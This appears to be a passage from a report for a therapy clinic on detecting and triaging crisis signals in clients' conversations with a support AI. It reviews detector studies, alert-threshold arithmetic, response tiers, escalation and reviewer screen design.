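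In an older study, *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events*, Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues (2023) analysed 840 messages that patients had sent through the Mayo Clinic's online portal. Half came from patients who, within 30 days, attempted suicide, died by suicide or needed hospital or emergency care for depression or suicidal thoughts. The best model identified 56% of those messages and wrongly flagged 31% of the others, which shows how faint the signs can be. Until the clinic has tested trend flags on its own clients, it should probably use them only to prepare for appointments.

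### Word lists, trained classifiers and LLM judges

A word list is the simplest detector. It runs instantly and costs almost nothing, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. But people in trouble often don't use the expected words. In the Mayo Clinic data, only 15 of the 420 messages from patients who went on to have a suicide-related event contained "suicide" or a related word. A list built around that word would have missed the other 96% of those messages, though some of the patients may not have been suicidal when they wrote. A broader list catches more but also produces many more false flags, and it needs regular updates for slang such as "unalive".

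A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of words are associated with risk. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) compared two classifiers on conversations from SafeUT, a crisis counselling app. A model based on word frequencies found 40% of the higher-risk conversations. A neural network that used context found 62%, but also raised more false alarms. Four reviewers read the 32 higher-risk conversations that the network had missed and judged 15 of them to be lower risk. The counsellors' original labels were therefore also uncertain, which limits how accurate any classifier trained on them can appear.

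An LLM judge needs only written instructions, not a training set, and the clinic can change the instructions in an afternoon. It can follow a conversation and handle phrases that nobody put on a list. But the instructions need testing. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* found that prompts without labelled examples did not reliably separate suicidal language from depression or anxiety in general. The study added eight examples before using the judge on its data. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues, 2026) also warns that general-purpose models can miss suicidal thoughts in people's natural writing.

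Many systems use a cascade, in which a fast detector flags conversations and a slower one checks the flags. Akpinar and colleagues cut the number of LLM calls by 97% this way on a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic. However, the second detector can't catch anything the first one misses. A company with millions of users may need to accept those misses. The clinic could afford to run an LLM judge on all 2,000 conversations and keep a word list as a backup that can only add flags.

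### Cerebral's Crisis Message Detector

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) is one of the fullest accounts of a crisis detector in everyday use. It describes the Crisis Message Detector, built by Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online. Patients could write to their care team by chat, so a message about suicide might wait behind requests to move an appointment. Cerebral built the detector to find crisis messages sooner. The patients were writing to people rather than to an AI, and the detector processed one message at a time.

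Every ten minutes, a script collected the new messages. A filter kept only those containing at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". A logistic regression, a type of statistical model, then used word frequencies to estimate the probability that each remaining message indicated a crisis. The script posted messages with high probabilities to the crisis team's Slack channel with a link to the patient's record, and a specialist pressed a button to mark each flag as appropriate or inappropriate. Suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence and self-injury counted as crises, as did ambiguous messages such as "I need help".

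In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% were true crises. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.975 and a positive predictive value of 0.66. That is about 25 alerts a day for the whole company, of which roughly 16 or 17 are real crises. This is impressive for such a simple model, but three details affect how to interpret it.

The researchers counted a crisis as missed by the detector only if a support worker noticed it and the specialists recorded it in a spreadsheet. They presumed that every other unflagged message was harmless. Company policy required staff to pass on all crises, but nobody read a random sample of unflagged messages to check for others. If one in 1,000 unflagged messages had been an unnoticed crisis, the detector would have missed about 100 more, and its sensitivity would have fallen to about 81%.

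The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the word filter. Its table shows 28 crises among the messages that failed the filter, but its text describes four, which fits the filter's reported sensitivity of 99.3%. The whole system caught about 97% of known crises if the correct number is four, and about 93% if it is 28. The published figure of 0.975 appears to leave out crises that failed the filter.

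The reported specificity of 0.970 likewise covers only the 9,795 messages that passed the filter. Over all messages, daily specificity was between 0.994 and 0.999. Anyone who combined 0.970 with the 0.55% crisis rate would predict that about 15% of alerts were true, far below the 66% that Cerebral saw. Readers can't interpret specificity unless they know which harmless messages it includes.

In an earlier test, the detector's specificity was only 12%. To get enough examples, the team had added messages that patients sent in the week before a known crisis. Harmless messages from a patient close to a crisis resemble crisis messages much more than routine ones like "thanks, see you Tuesday" do. The clinic's clients talk with the AI about their troubles all week, so their harmless conversations may be harder to distinguish from crises than Cerebral's harmless messages were.

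The median time from message to triage was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the detector, according to an internal analysis, responses to chat messages took over nine hours on average. The figures aren't fully comparable, because a few very long waits raise an average much more than a median, and the older figure seems to cover chat messages in general. But these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from nine hours to about ten minutes. Specialists usually dealt with an alert within a minute, so most of the remaining wait came before the alert appeared. The measured time ended when the specialist pressed the button, and the study did not measure how soon anyone reached the patient or what happened next.

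### How well language models recognise a crisis

Swaminathan and colleagues suggested trying large language models next, and researchers have since tested many. Nelson and colleagues evaluated a filter from Verily, a health technology company where most of them worked. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, the filter caught 99.0% of the crises and left 99.2% of the other messages unflagged. OpenAI's general moderation filter caught only 42% of the crises, though OpenAI had not designed it to detect all eight types of crisis.

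About nine in ten of the simulated crisis messages were explicit, and the harmless messages were about topics like appointments, insurance and diet. On a second set of 794 messages, drawn from material about suicide and self-harm, the Verily filter still caught 98.2% of the crises, but its specificity fell to 85.9%.

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians found hazards in 165 of 2,000 messages, including heart symptoms, pregnancy complications and drug use as well as mental health problems. The researchers tested rules, trained classifiers and three leading language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), alone and in combinations. None reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity.

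The table shows how many false alerts each result would mean if the clinic applied it once to each of its 1,980 harmless conversations.

| Test | Material | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alerts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Same filter | 794 messages on suicide and self-harm | 98.2% | 85.9% | 279 |
| Areias and colleagues, Sword Health detector | 400 simulated conversations | 92% | 85% | 297 |
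| Basu and colleagues, best balanced single tool | 2,000 real patient messages | 59.4% | 59.2% | 808 |

Basu and colleagues could increase sensitivity to 85.5%, but the tool then produced 729 alerts per 1,000 messages. Choosing 729 messages at random would have found about 73% of the hazards, so the tool did only modestly better than chance. A more sensitive arrangement found 93.9% with 878 alerts, which is close to reading every message. Three physicians agreed well on which messages were hazardous, so vague messages alone don't explain the poor results. However, the tools had to judge single short texts about any medical problem, and the three companies have since released newer models.

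The best evidence for a service like the clinic's is still the Ash sample from Stamatis and colleagues, which had five false flags. False alert counts from the harder test sets are probably too high, because those sets contain far more borderline material than a normal week of conversations. But a clinic that also wants to detect psychosis or medication problems can't assume it will match Ash's accuracy without testing.

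Disagreement among human experts also limits the scores. In the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, four experts sorted 206 messages into six types of crisis or none. Their average agreement was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and gpt-4o-mini's agreement with them was 0.65. When one expert labeled a message an anxiety crisis, another labeled it no crisis about half the time. Where experts disagree, there is no settled label for a model to match, so the clinic's own staff should label some conversations together before they choose a detector.

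Safeguards can also be erratic. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and its crisis banner appeared in only four. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none once the researchers added normal blood test results. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did. The clinic can check for this kind of fault by adding irrelevant details to real crisis messages and seeing whether the flag disappears.

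### Where to set the alert threshold

Many detectors produce a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alert. The right level depends on how much harm, wasted time and expense each false alert causes (C_fp, for "false positive") and how much each missed case causes (C_fn, for "false negative").

Suppose a conversation has probability p of needing attention. If the software flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp, because the alert is a waste only if nothing is wrong. If the software leaves it alone, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Flagging is the better choice when

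(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

At Cerebral, the researchers asked six people (clinicians, business leaders and data scientists) how many false alerts each would be willing to review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20. A miss is therefore treated as 20 times as bad as a false alert, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 20), or 0.048.

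Yet the deployed threshold was 0.01, which by the formula implies accepting 99 false alerts for each miss avoided. The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so about 5% of messages with a score of 0.05 really are crises. Swaminathan and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled messages, which can differ from the formula's threshold when the scores are inaccurate. The scores were poorly calibrated on their earlier test set. Swaminathan and colleagues don't directly explain the gap, but it shows why a clinic should check its detector's scores against real outcomes before using the formula.

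With a ratio of 20 to 1, the clinic is willing to send an alert that has only a 1 in 21 chance of being true. Most alerts will score higher, so more than one in 21 will be true. This is how two thirds of Cerebral's alerts could be true even with a very low threshold.

The ratio should differ between types of flag. For suicide risk, 20 to 1 may be too low, and the clinic's clients might well choose a higher number than its managers would. For possible over-reliance, 3 to 1 might be enough, which gives a threshold of 25%. The formula also weights every false alert equally, although the fortieth in a day probably does more harm than the first because of alarm fatigue.

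LLM judges often answer only yes or no, which leaves no probability to compare with a threshold. A clinic can instead run the judge several times and count the votes, as Stamatis and colleagues did. This gives only rough control over how many conversations raise an alert. Bentley and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same judge nearly always agree, so most conversations will get either every vote or none.

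Another approach is to limit alerts to the number staff have time to review. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* suggests flagging only the top few percent of patients each week. For the clinic, flagging the top 2% of conversations would mean 40 alerts every week. This makes the workload predictable, but in a week when 60 clients were in trouble, at least 20 would go unflagged however high they scored. The clinic would do better to treat alerts beyond the limit as a sign that it needs more reviewers than to ignore them.

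### How many alerts the clinic would get

The share of alerts that are true follows from the base rate, sensitivity and specificity:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The clinic has 20 true cases among its 2,000 weekly conversations. With a sensitivity of 95%, the software flags 19 of them and misses one. With a specificity of 99%, it also flags 1% of the 1,980 harmless conversations, or about 20. The reviewers get about 39 alerts, about half of them for true cases.

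| Base rate | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (20 cases) | 99% | 19 | 20 | 39 | 49% |
| 1% (20 cases) | 95% | 19 | 99 | 118 | 16% |
| 0.1% (2 cases) | 99% | 2 | 20 | 22 | 9% |

Lowering specificity from 99% to 95% triples the number of alerts without finding any more clients in trouble. At three minutes each, reading the flagged conversations would take about six hours a week instead of two, not counting calls to clients. A separate detector for a rare problem, such as threats to others, would operate at the lower base rate, where only about 9% of alerts are true.

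Each new type of flag adds false alerts. Six detectors, each with 99% specificity, would together send nearly 120 false alerts a week if their errors didn't overlap, which is more than the single detector with 95% specificity sends. The clinic might therefore send immediate alerts for danger and serious AI errors, and show possible over-reliance or silence in the notes for the next appointment.

The clinic can use the same arithmetic to decide whether a more sensitive setting is worthwhile. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 98% would find an extra 0.6 cases a week. At 20 to 1, that would justify up to 12 more false alerts a week. If the new setting produced 80 more, the clinic would do better to improve the detector or its instructions.

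According to *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, the burden on clinicians depends on the number of alerts, how a service handles repeated alerts about one patient, and how often the treating clinician already knows about the risk. If five of the clinic's 39 alerts concern one client whom the therapist called yesterday, the reviewer can handle them together. The software should still show any new detail, because a client with known suicidal thoughts may have made a plan since the call.

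## Sorting alerts by urgency and sending them to the right person

The clinic's reviewers can expect about 39 alerts a week, about half of them true. Some of the true ones can wait for the next appointment, while others need a phone call within the hour. The clinic has to decide how urgent each alert is, who receives it, and what happens if that person doesn't respond. Services that monitor patients at home have faced the same decisions for years, and most of the evidence comes from them.

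### Tiers and response windows

A tier is a level of urgency with its own response window. Interaktor, a Swedish app for cancer patients, has two tiers, yellow and red. In a trial at two Stockholm hospitals, 74 patients having chemotherapy for breast cancer used it to report on 14 symptoms every weekday. A nurse was expected to phone the patient the same day after a yellow alert and within an hour after a red one. *Nurses’ perceptions of a digital supportive intervention for patients with breast cancer* (Rooth, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,094 yellow alerts and 182 red ones over almost two years.

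That is only about two red alerts a week, shared between two clinics. Even so, the nurses sometimes missed the one-hour target because they were with other patients, couldn't interrupt a task or were short of staff. The study interviewed only four nurses and doesn't report how often this happened. But it suggests that a short deadline is hard to meet even when alerts are rare, because someone has to be free at an unpredictable moment.

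An alert's tier should depend on how bad the outcome could be and how soon it could happen, rather than on the detector's score, which measures how likely the problem is. A 30% chance that a client plans to end their life is more urgent than a 95% chance that a client is sleeping badly. The clinic uses the threshold formula to decide whether to send an alert and the tier to set the deadline.

Labels seem to help staff choose which alerts to open first. Strachna, Asan and Stetson (2022), in *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings*, describe 36,838 alerts from patient questionnaires at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The first alerts had no labels, and after a few months the staff asked for colours. During office hours, the median response time was half an hour for red alerts, one hour for yellow ones and two hours for unlabelled ones.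 Staff also recorded 57% of red alerts in the patient's notes, and 28% of unlabelled ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that clinicians agreed with the labels, though the colour may have influenced what they wrote down.

Some waits were much longer than the medians. The standard deviation of the office-hours response times was 185 hours, so some alerts must have stayed open for weeks. The clinic should check its slowest response times every month as well as the median.

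Lower-tier alerts also don't reliably precede higher-tier ones. Daly, Nicholas and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Remote Monitoring Program for Symptoms Among Adults With Cancer*, studied 217 patients at the same centre who could report symptoms every day. Of the new red alerts the researchers analysed, 45% had no yellow alert for the same symptom in the week before. If suicidal crises develop similarly, a therapist who reads the milder alerts every Friday will still get no warning of some crises.

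### Grouping alerts and handling some automatically

Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam runs a home blood-pressure programme in which patients send in readings and specialised nurses review the alerts. In *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025) studied one year of alerts from 174 users.

| Stage | Number in one year |
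|---|---|
| All alerts | 17,293 |
| Alerts left for a nurse after automatic handling | 3,646 |
| Nurse actions, after combining each user's alerts from the same day | 2,101 |
| Actions that included a phone consultation or message | 475 |
| Actions that changed the treatment | 150 |

The software handled 79% of the alerts by itself, but most of these only recorded that a user had missed a measurement. Without the alerts about missed measurements and inactive users, the share falls to about 36%. The clinic can probably automate similar housekeeping, such as a friendly message to a client who has stopped using the AI, but the 79% figure is not a reason to expect software to close as large a share of its alerts about distress.

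Combining each user's alerts from the same day cut the nurses' tasks by 42%. The Interaktor nurses similarly found that one report with several severe symptoms set off several alerts but usually needed only one call. However, grouping can hide useful information. In the study by Daly and colleagues, 5.9% of reports with one red alert preceded an emergency visit or hospital admission within a week, compared with 22.9% of reports with five or more. A grouped alert should therefore show how many separate concerns it contains. The most urgent concern should determine the tier, and the clock should start with the first alert. If each new message restarted the clock, a client who kept writing would keep moving back in the queue.

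At Maasstad, 25 users (about 15%) set off more than half of the alerts that nurses handled. The team reviewed these users and found something to change for 13 of them. Three could have higher personal limits, three needed better instructions for measuring, and seven left the programme for ordinary appointments because they lacked digital skills or couldn't keep to the schedule.

The clinic should also review its most frequent sources of alerts, but the remedy will often differ from the one for blood pressure, where a doctor can decide that a higher reading is acceptable for a particular patient. A therapist can't treat frequent suicidal thoughts as acceptable, but could agree with the client on fixed days for a call and ask for an immediate alert only when something changes, such as when the client has a new plan or gains access to a method.

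Some systems let the patient close an alert. In the Dutch trial SYMPRO-Lung, the app asked patients whether the symptom was still present, and patients requested no follow-up for 35% of alerts. Letting patients decide is reasonable when the question covers the past week and a symptom such as constipation has since passed. It would be a poor way to close a suicide alert, because a client may play down the danger to avoid a call.

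### What goes missing when alerts fall

Of the nurses' 2,101 actions at Maasstad, 77% were purely administrative, meaning they closed the alert and involved no change in treatment or contact with the user. Van Steenkiste and colleagues therefore calculated the effect of raising the programme's limits a little. Raising the limit for diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) from 105 to 110 would remove 47% of diastolic alerts, and raising the systolic limit from 170 to 180 would remove 54% of systolic alerts. Together, the two changes would save the nurses nearly 6,000 minutes a year.

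The calculation assumes that alerts closed administratively had no clinical value, which nobody tested. A nurse who sees a high reading, checks the record and decides to wait has made a clinical judgement, even if the software logs it as administrative. The researchers also had no clinical data on the users, so they couldn't check what happened to them afterwards. They report no emergency admissions or major heart problems since the programme began, but that was under the old limits.

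The higher limits would also remove alerts that nurses did act on. The study describes only a small rise, of three or four percentage points, in the share of alerts that need clinical action, but the total number of alerts would be much smaller. By the study's own percentages, the number leading to clinical action would fall from 550 to about 308. Roughly 40% of the time saved comes from calls and messages that would no longer happen. Separate alerts for a series of high readings would still bring some of the patients whose alerts were removed to a nurse's attention, but the study doesn't report how many.

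A Danish study found the same problem and reduced alerts by much more. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, used wearable sensors to monitor 98 people who had just left hospital in Copenhagen. Without any filter, the median was 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing faulty signals reduced it only to 67. The researchers then required milder problems to last longer before triggering an alert, and the median fell to 5. For example, blood oxygen of 92% had to last an hour, but 80% needed to last only a minute.

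Three patients had a serious medical event during the monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before these events, the unfiltered system would have sent 17, 22 and 34 alerts, and the filtered one 0, 3 and 8. Even the unfiltered alerts gave little useful warning, because all three counts were below the median for an ordinary day. The researchers acknowledge that three events are too few to tell whether the filter still catches real deterioration.

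The rule itself would suit conversations well. Low mood could trigger an alert only when it persists over several chats, while a stated plan for suicide would trigger one immediately. Before adopting such a rule, the clinic could leave the old alerts on for a month and mark those the new rule would remove. If reviewers phoned any of the clients in the marked alerts and judged the call worthwhile, the rule is too strict.

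### Whether a call after an alert helps

PRO B, a German trial in metastatic breast cancer, provides the strongest recent evidence that people benefit from this kind of follow-up. *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Karsten, Gebert and colleagues, August 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 924 patients at 52 centres to usual care or to weekly questionnaires on a phone. When a patient's answers got clearly worse, the software emailed the centre, and a nurse or doctor was expected to phone the patient within 48 hours.

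After six months, the monitored patients' fatigue scores were 5.4 points lower than those of the usual-care group, more than the 3.3 points the researchers considered important to patients. The monitored patients also had better physical functioning. Overall quality of life differed by 0.8 points, below the 2.9-point threshold for an important difference. After a year, 87.6% of the monitored patients and 84.7% of the usual-care group were alive, but the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, partly because they lost track of more patients in the usual-care group.

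The fatigue result also has weaknesses. Patients answered the first questionnaire after random assignment, and the monitored group already reported less fatigue. The analysis adjusted for this difference, but patients may have known which group they were in, and the monitored group returned more questionnaires. The effect is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

Trained staff at the trial's centres contacted the patient in response to 2,559 of 3,019 alerts. They made 2,194 of these contacts within 48 hours, so about 73% of all alerts met the target.

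Nearly half of the contacts (48.5%) needed no further action. These calls may still have been part of what helped patients, so counting them as wasted, as the Maasstad calculation did with administrative actions, could understate their value. In *Providers’ perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring* (Breidenbach, Hage and colleagues, 2026), staff said that patients appreciated the calls and felt in good hands. The trial can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the weekly questionnaires.

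### Alerting the client instead of the staff

*Quality of life after patient-initiated vs physician-initiated response to symptom monitoring* (Billingy, Tromp and colleagues, 2023) reports on SYMPRO-Lung, a trial that tested whether staff need to receive the alerts. It included 515 people with lung cancer at 13 Dutch hospitals, which switched from usual care to weekly symptom questionnaires one after another, in random order. At some hospitals, alerts went to staff, who were to contact the patient within 24 hours on weekdays. At others, alerts went to the patient, with advice to contact the hospital within the same time.

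After 15 weeks, quality of life was similar whether alerts went to staff or to patients. The summary score, which runs from 0 to 100, differed by 0.5 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 4.2), and physical functioning by 0.3 points. The two alert groups together did better than the usual care group by 4.9 points on the summary score and 7.0 on physical functioning. Alerts led to direct action about as often in both groups, 68% of the time when staff received them and 61% when patients did.

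This result is attractive for a busy clinic because the client, rather than the staff, takes the first step. But the comparison between the two alert groups is weaker than the comparison with usual care. The researchers planned for 146 patients in each alert group but recruited only 89 for the group in which patients received the alerts, and only 70 of those completed the final questionnaire. They calculated that the trial had 59% power for the summary score, below the 80% they had planned.

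They also concluded that patient alerts were no worse because the estimated difference was below a preset margin. The usual, stricter test requires the whole confidence interval to stay within the margin, but on both main scores the interval extends somewhat beyond it.

Emotional functioning is the score closest to the clinic's work, but its result is the least certain. The score rose by 7.4 points when staff received the alerts and by 1.8 when patients did. After adjustment, the difference was 4.1 points in favour of staff alerts, with an interval from 9.4 in their favour to 1.2 against. The trial therefore can't rule out a real emotional benefit from having a nurse call first.

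There are further reasons to doubt that a suicidal client will call the clinic when told to. The most common causes of alerts in SYMPRO-Lung were fatigue, pain and constipation. A person with these symptoms usually wants relief and has no reason to hide them. A suicidal client may feel hopeless or ashamed, fear a forced hospital stay, or not want to be stopped. If the clinic only tells this client to call, it relies on them to do something the crisis may have left them unable to do. PRO B provides little evidence about such clients, since psychological or emotional concerns made up only about 5% of the calls, according to CURE (2026), a magazine for cancer patients.

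The clinic could still use client alerts for milder problems, such as a reminder to ask the prescriber about a side effect. For serious problems, it can alert both the client and the care team. Memorial Sloan Kettering did this with its questionnaires. An on-screen message advised patients to call if they were worried, and the care team received an alert at the same time. In PRO B, patients didn't know when their answers had caused an alert (Doppelbauer, Hage and colleagues, 2025, *Quantitative assessment of visual designs for communicating patient-reported outcomes*), so they couldn't notice if a call they were due never came.

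### Who receives the alert

The client's own therapist knows the client best but may be in a session, on holiday or asleep. Grow Therapy's help page for coach doesn't mention a stand-in for a therapist who is away. In PRO B, study nurses handled most alerts, and at one centre a doctor took over when the study office was empty because of illness. One nurse doubted that the system would work in routine care because the doctors don't always have time to read their email. Another centre enrolled fewer patients because the number of alerts was causing stress.

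A shared inbox makes absences less of a problem. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, 501 staff in 191 teams handled the alerts, with a median of five people per inbox. They passed 4.4% of alerts to another team and marked 16.7% for a colleague. However, each person sharing an inbox may assume that someone else has opened the alert.

Each morning, the Interaktor nurses agreed who would carry the alert phone that day. That nurse told the patient's regular nurse about any alert, so the patient could still talk to someone familiar. The clinic could similarly name one duty reviewer for each shift, who would open every urgent alert and bring in the client's therapist if available. Otherwise, the duty reviewer would call the client.

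### Nights and weekends

About 46% of the alerts at Memorial Sloan Kettering arrived outside office hours. The median response time was one hour during office hours, six hours on weekday nights and 22 hours at weekends. On weekday nights, staff responded to red alerts after a median of two hours and yellow ones after six. At weekends the colour made little difference, with medians of 21 hours for red alerts and 23 for yellow ones. Most of the programmes told patients that nobody read the inbox outside office hours and that they should phone their doctor about urgent symptoms.

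Other programmes avoid the problem by controlling when reports arrive. SYMPRO-Lung opened its questionnaire only on weekdays, and PRO B sent questionnaires from Monday to Friday. Maasstad let patients measure at weekends but left the alerts until Monday. Interaktor asked patients to report between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays, but some sent reports at night or at weekends. The next working day, the nurses found unanswered alerts and didn't know whether the patient had already sought help elsewhere.

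A clinic that offers an AI for support between appointments can't easily limit it to office hours, because many clients will want it in the evenings and on weekends. If 46% of its alerts also came outside office hours, the clinic would get about 18 of these a week, and about nine would be real cases. Leaving them all until the next working day would be hard to defend.

Few of these alerts need an immediate response, however. In the Interaktor study, 14% of alerts were red. At that rate, the clinic would get five or six red alerts a week, two or three of them outside office hours. A suicide detector may well produce a higher share, so the clinic should measure its own. One on-call reviewer could handle red alerts as they come and check the others once a day at weekends. Clients can use the AI 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week. The office is open for perhaps 40 of those hours, so someone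 must be on call for the other 72. Most of the cost is for keeping someone available, and a small clinic could share that cost with other clinics or pay a crisis service to take the red alerts.

If the clinic can't arrange this, it has to design the system to work when no one is in the office. The AI must then direct the client to services that are open, and the clinic must not promise a response it can't provide.

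### When nobody responds

An alert needs two deadlines, one for opening it and one for contacting the client. If only opening has a deadline, a reviewer can open an alert, get called away and leave a record that looks complete. The opening deadline is still needed because without it, nobody will notice an unopened alert until the deadline for contacting the client is close.

When the first deadline passes, the software should automatically send the alert to a second named person. Staff at Memorial Sloan Kettering wanted reminders and automatic escalation of this kind. The second person should receive the alert by a different route, such as a phone call if the first alert was a text message, in case the first route has failed. The first person should also see that a colleague has taken over, so that the client doesn't get two calls.

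Sometimes the reviewer responds in time but the client doesn't answer. If the client has known risk factors, Grow Therapy suggests that its therapists consider calling the emergency contact on file. If there is still serious concern about immediate safety, the therapist may ask local emergency services for a welfare check or call a mobile crisis team. The therapist should record every attempt and the reasons for each decision. The clinic therefore needs a current address and an emergency contact before the client starts using the AI.

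A person should always read the conversation before anyone requests a welfare check. About half of the clinic's alerts are false, and a visit from the police can frighten or endanger a client who was never at risk.

### What the AI does while the alert waits

Even with a good response window, the client is alone with the software for a while. The simplest option is for the AI to continue as before, so that the client keeps a source of support and isn't penalised for being honest. But the AI may say something harmful when the client is most vulnerable, and a client who finds the chat comforting may put off calling a person.

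The AI can also show crisis contacts and continue the conversation, which gives the client a way to reach someone immediately even when no one at the clinic is available. False alarms can do harm here too. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who typed "suicide" to the chatbot Woebot because she feared she might one day become suicidal. Woebot responded as if she were in danger, and she thought this could have made things worse if she hadn't already been through therapy. Clients who see the same message every week may also stop reading it.

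Pausing the chat, as coach does, prevents further bad replies but also takes support away from someone who has just disclosed something painful. If only the therapist can lift the pause, a client locked out at 8 p.m. on Friday may have to wait 61 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Clients may learn from this to avoid certain words, which would give the detector less information. If the clinic paused the chat after every alert, it would mistakenly lock out about 20 clients a week at 99% specificity and about 99 clients a week at 95% specificity.

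As a compromise, the clinic could restrict the AI without closing the chat. The AI could stop giving advice, show crisis contacts, offer to help the client call someone, and display the safety plan that the client and therapist wrote together. The clinic would have to test this carefully, since it still depends on the AI's behaviour in a crisis. For milder alerts, the AI can continue but avoid the subject of the alert. For example, if a client has stopped taking lithium, the AI could help them with a breathing exercise but leave all questions about the medicine to a person.

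Whatever the clinic chooses, a pause should have its own deadline. If no reviewer has looked at the case by then, the software should escalate the alert rather than reopen the chat or leave the client waiting.

### How much staff time the alerts take

van Steenkiste and colleagues assumed that an administrative action takes five minutes and a clinical one ten. On that basis, the Maasstad nurses spent about four hours a week on alerts. The study gives this as 6.2 minutes per user per month, but that figure spreads the work over a full year, although the average user took part for only about seven months. For the time that users were active, it comes to about 11 minutes a month.

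The clinic can start with the same assumptions of five minutes for a false alert and ten for a true one. The last column shows the results if a true alert takes 45 minutes, which may be more realistic when it leads to a call with a distressed client, a talk with the therapist and a note in the record.

| Specificity | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | Hours, at 10 minutes per true alert | Hours, at 45 minutes per true alert |
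|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 | 20 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| 95% | 19 | 99 | 11.4 | 22.5 |

The less specific detector more than doubles the work when calls take ten minutes, but adds only about 40% when they take 45, because most of the time then goes to clients who need it. Better software can't reduce the time those clients need, so the clinic has to plan for it. The clinic should measure how long its own reviewers take before it decides on staffing, and add the on-call hours separately. Alarm fatigue is a further problem that these hours don't account for.

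### A sample triage table

The table shows how the clinic might combine these parts. The windows are starting points for discussion, and the clinic should change them if its staff can't meet them or if clients are harmed while waiting. "Duty reviewer" includes the on-call reviewer outside office hours.

| Tier | Examples | Who receives it | Response window | What the AI does meanwhile | If nobody responds |
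|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A plan for suicide; a threat to a named person; AI advice that could cause serious harm within hours | Duty reviewer, with a copy to the therapist | Open within 15 minutes; try to reach the client within 1 hour | Shows crisis or emergency contacts and stops the normal chat | Goes to a second reviewer after 15 minutes and to the clinical lead after 30 |
| Amber | Suicidal thoughts without a plan; a client who has stopped taking lithium | Duty reviewer, with a copy to the therapist | Contact the same day if it arrives by 3 p.m., otherwise by noon the next day, including weekends | Shows relevant contacts and continues, but gives no advice on the subject of the alert | Goes to the clinical lead when the window ends |
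| Routine | Sleep that has worsened over several weeks; possible over-reliance on the AI | The client's therapist | Read before the next appointment, and within 7 days at the latest | Continues | Goes to the duty reviewer after 7 days |
| Automatic | Two weeks of silence from a client with no earlier concerns | Nobody at first | None | Sends a short message asking how the client is | Becomes routine if the client doesn't reply within 3 days |

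## What the reviewer sees on the screen

When a reviewer opens an alert, the screen has to help them decide what to do before the response window closes. The clinic estimates that reading a whole conversation takes about three minutes, and a therapist between appointments may have less. A good screen therefore shows a short overview first, with the full text a click or two away.

| Layer | Decision it serves | What is lost without it |
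|---|---|---|
| List of clients | Whom to look at first | An urgent client waits behind routine ones, and unread conversations go unnoticed |
| Summary of one client | Whether to read more, and what to raise at the next appointment | The reviewer has to read every conversation in full or skip some |
| Passage that caused the flag | Whether the alert is true and how urgent it is | The reviewer has to search the transcript or trust the software's label |
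| Whole transcript | Whether it is safe to close the alert, and what to say on the phone | Nobody can find what the flag and the summary left out |
| Trend over weeks | Whether this is a change for this client | The reviewer sees separate bad days and misses a steady decline |

### RECOVER's list of patients

RECOVER, a research system for people recovering at home from stomach or bowel cancer surgery, has a version of most of these layers. Patients talk with an AI through a smart speaker every day, and staff see the results on a web page. Yang, Lu and colleagues (*RECOVER*, 2026) interviewed five patients, then designed the system in seven online sessions with three doctors and two patient coordinators.

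The staff chose 13 questions for the AI to cover, on symptoms such as breathing trouble, fever and wound problems, and decided how serious each symptom was. One doctor explained that stoic patients call their breathlessness manageable when it needs urgent attention. The staff therefore wanted the screen to mark breathlessness as "most severe" even if the patient rated it 1 out of 10. The researchers had planned to use colour to show how bad a symptom was, but the staff asked for colour to show how important it was and a number to show its severity.

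The clinic has the same problem with clients who play down suicidal thoughts. Its screen could use colour for the alert's tier and show the client's own rating separately.

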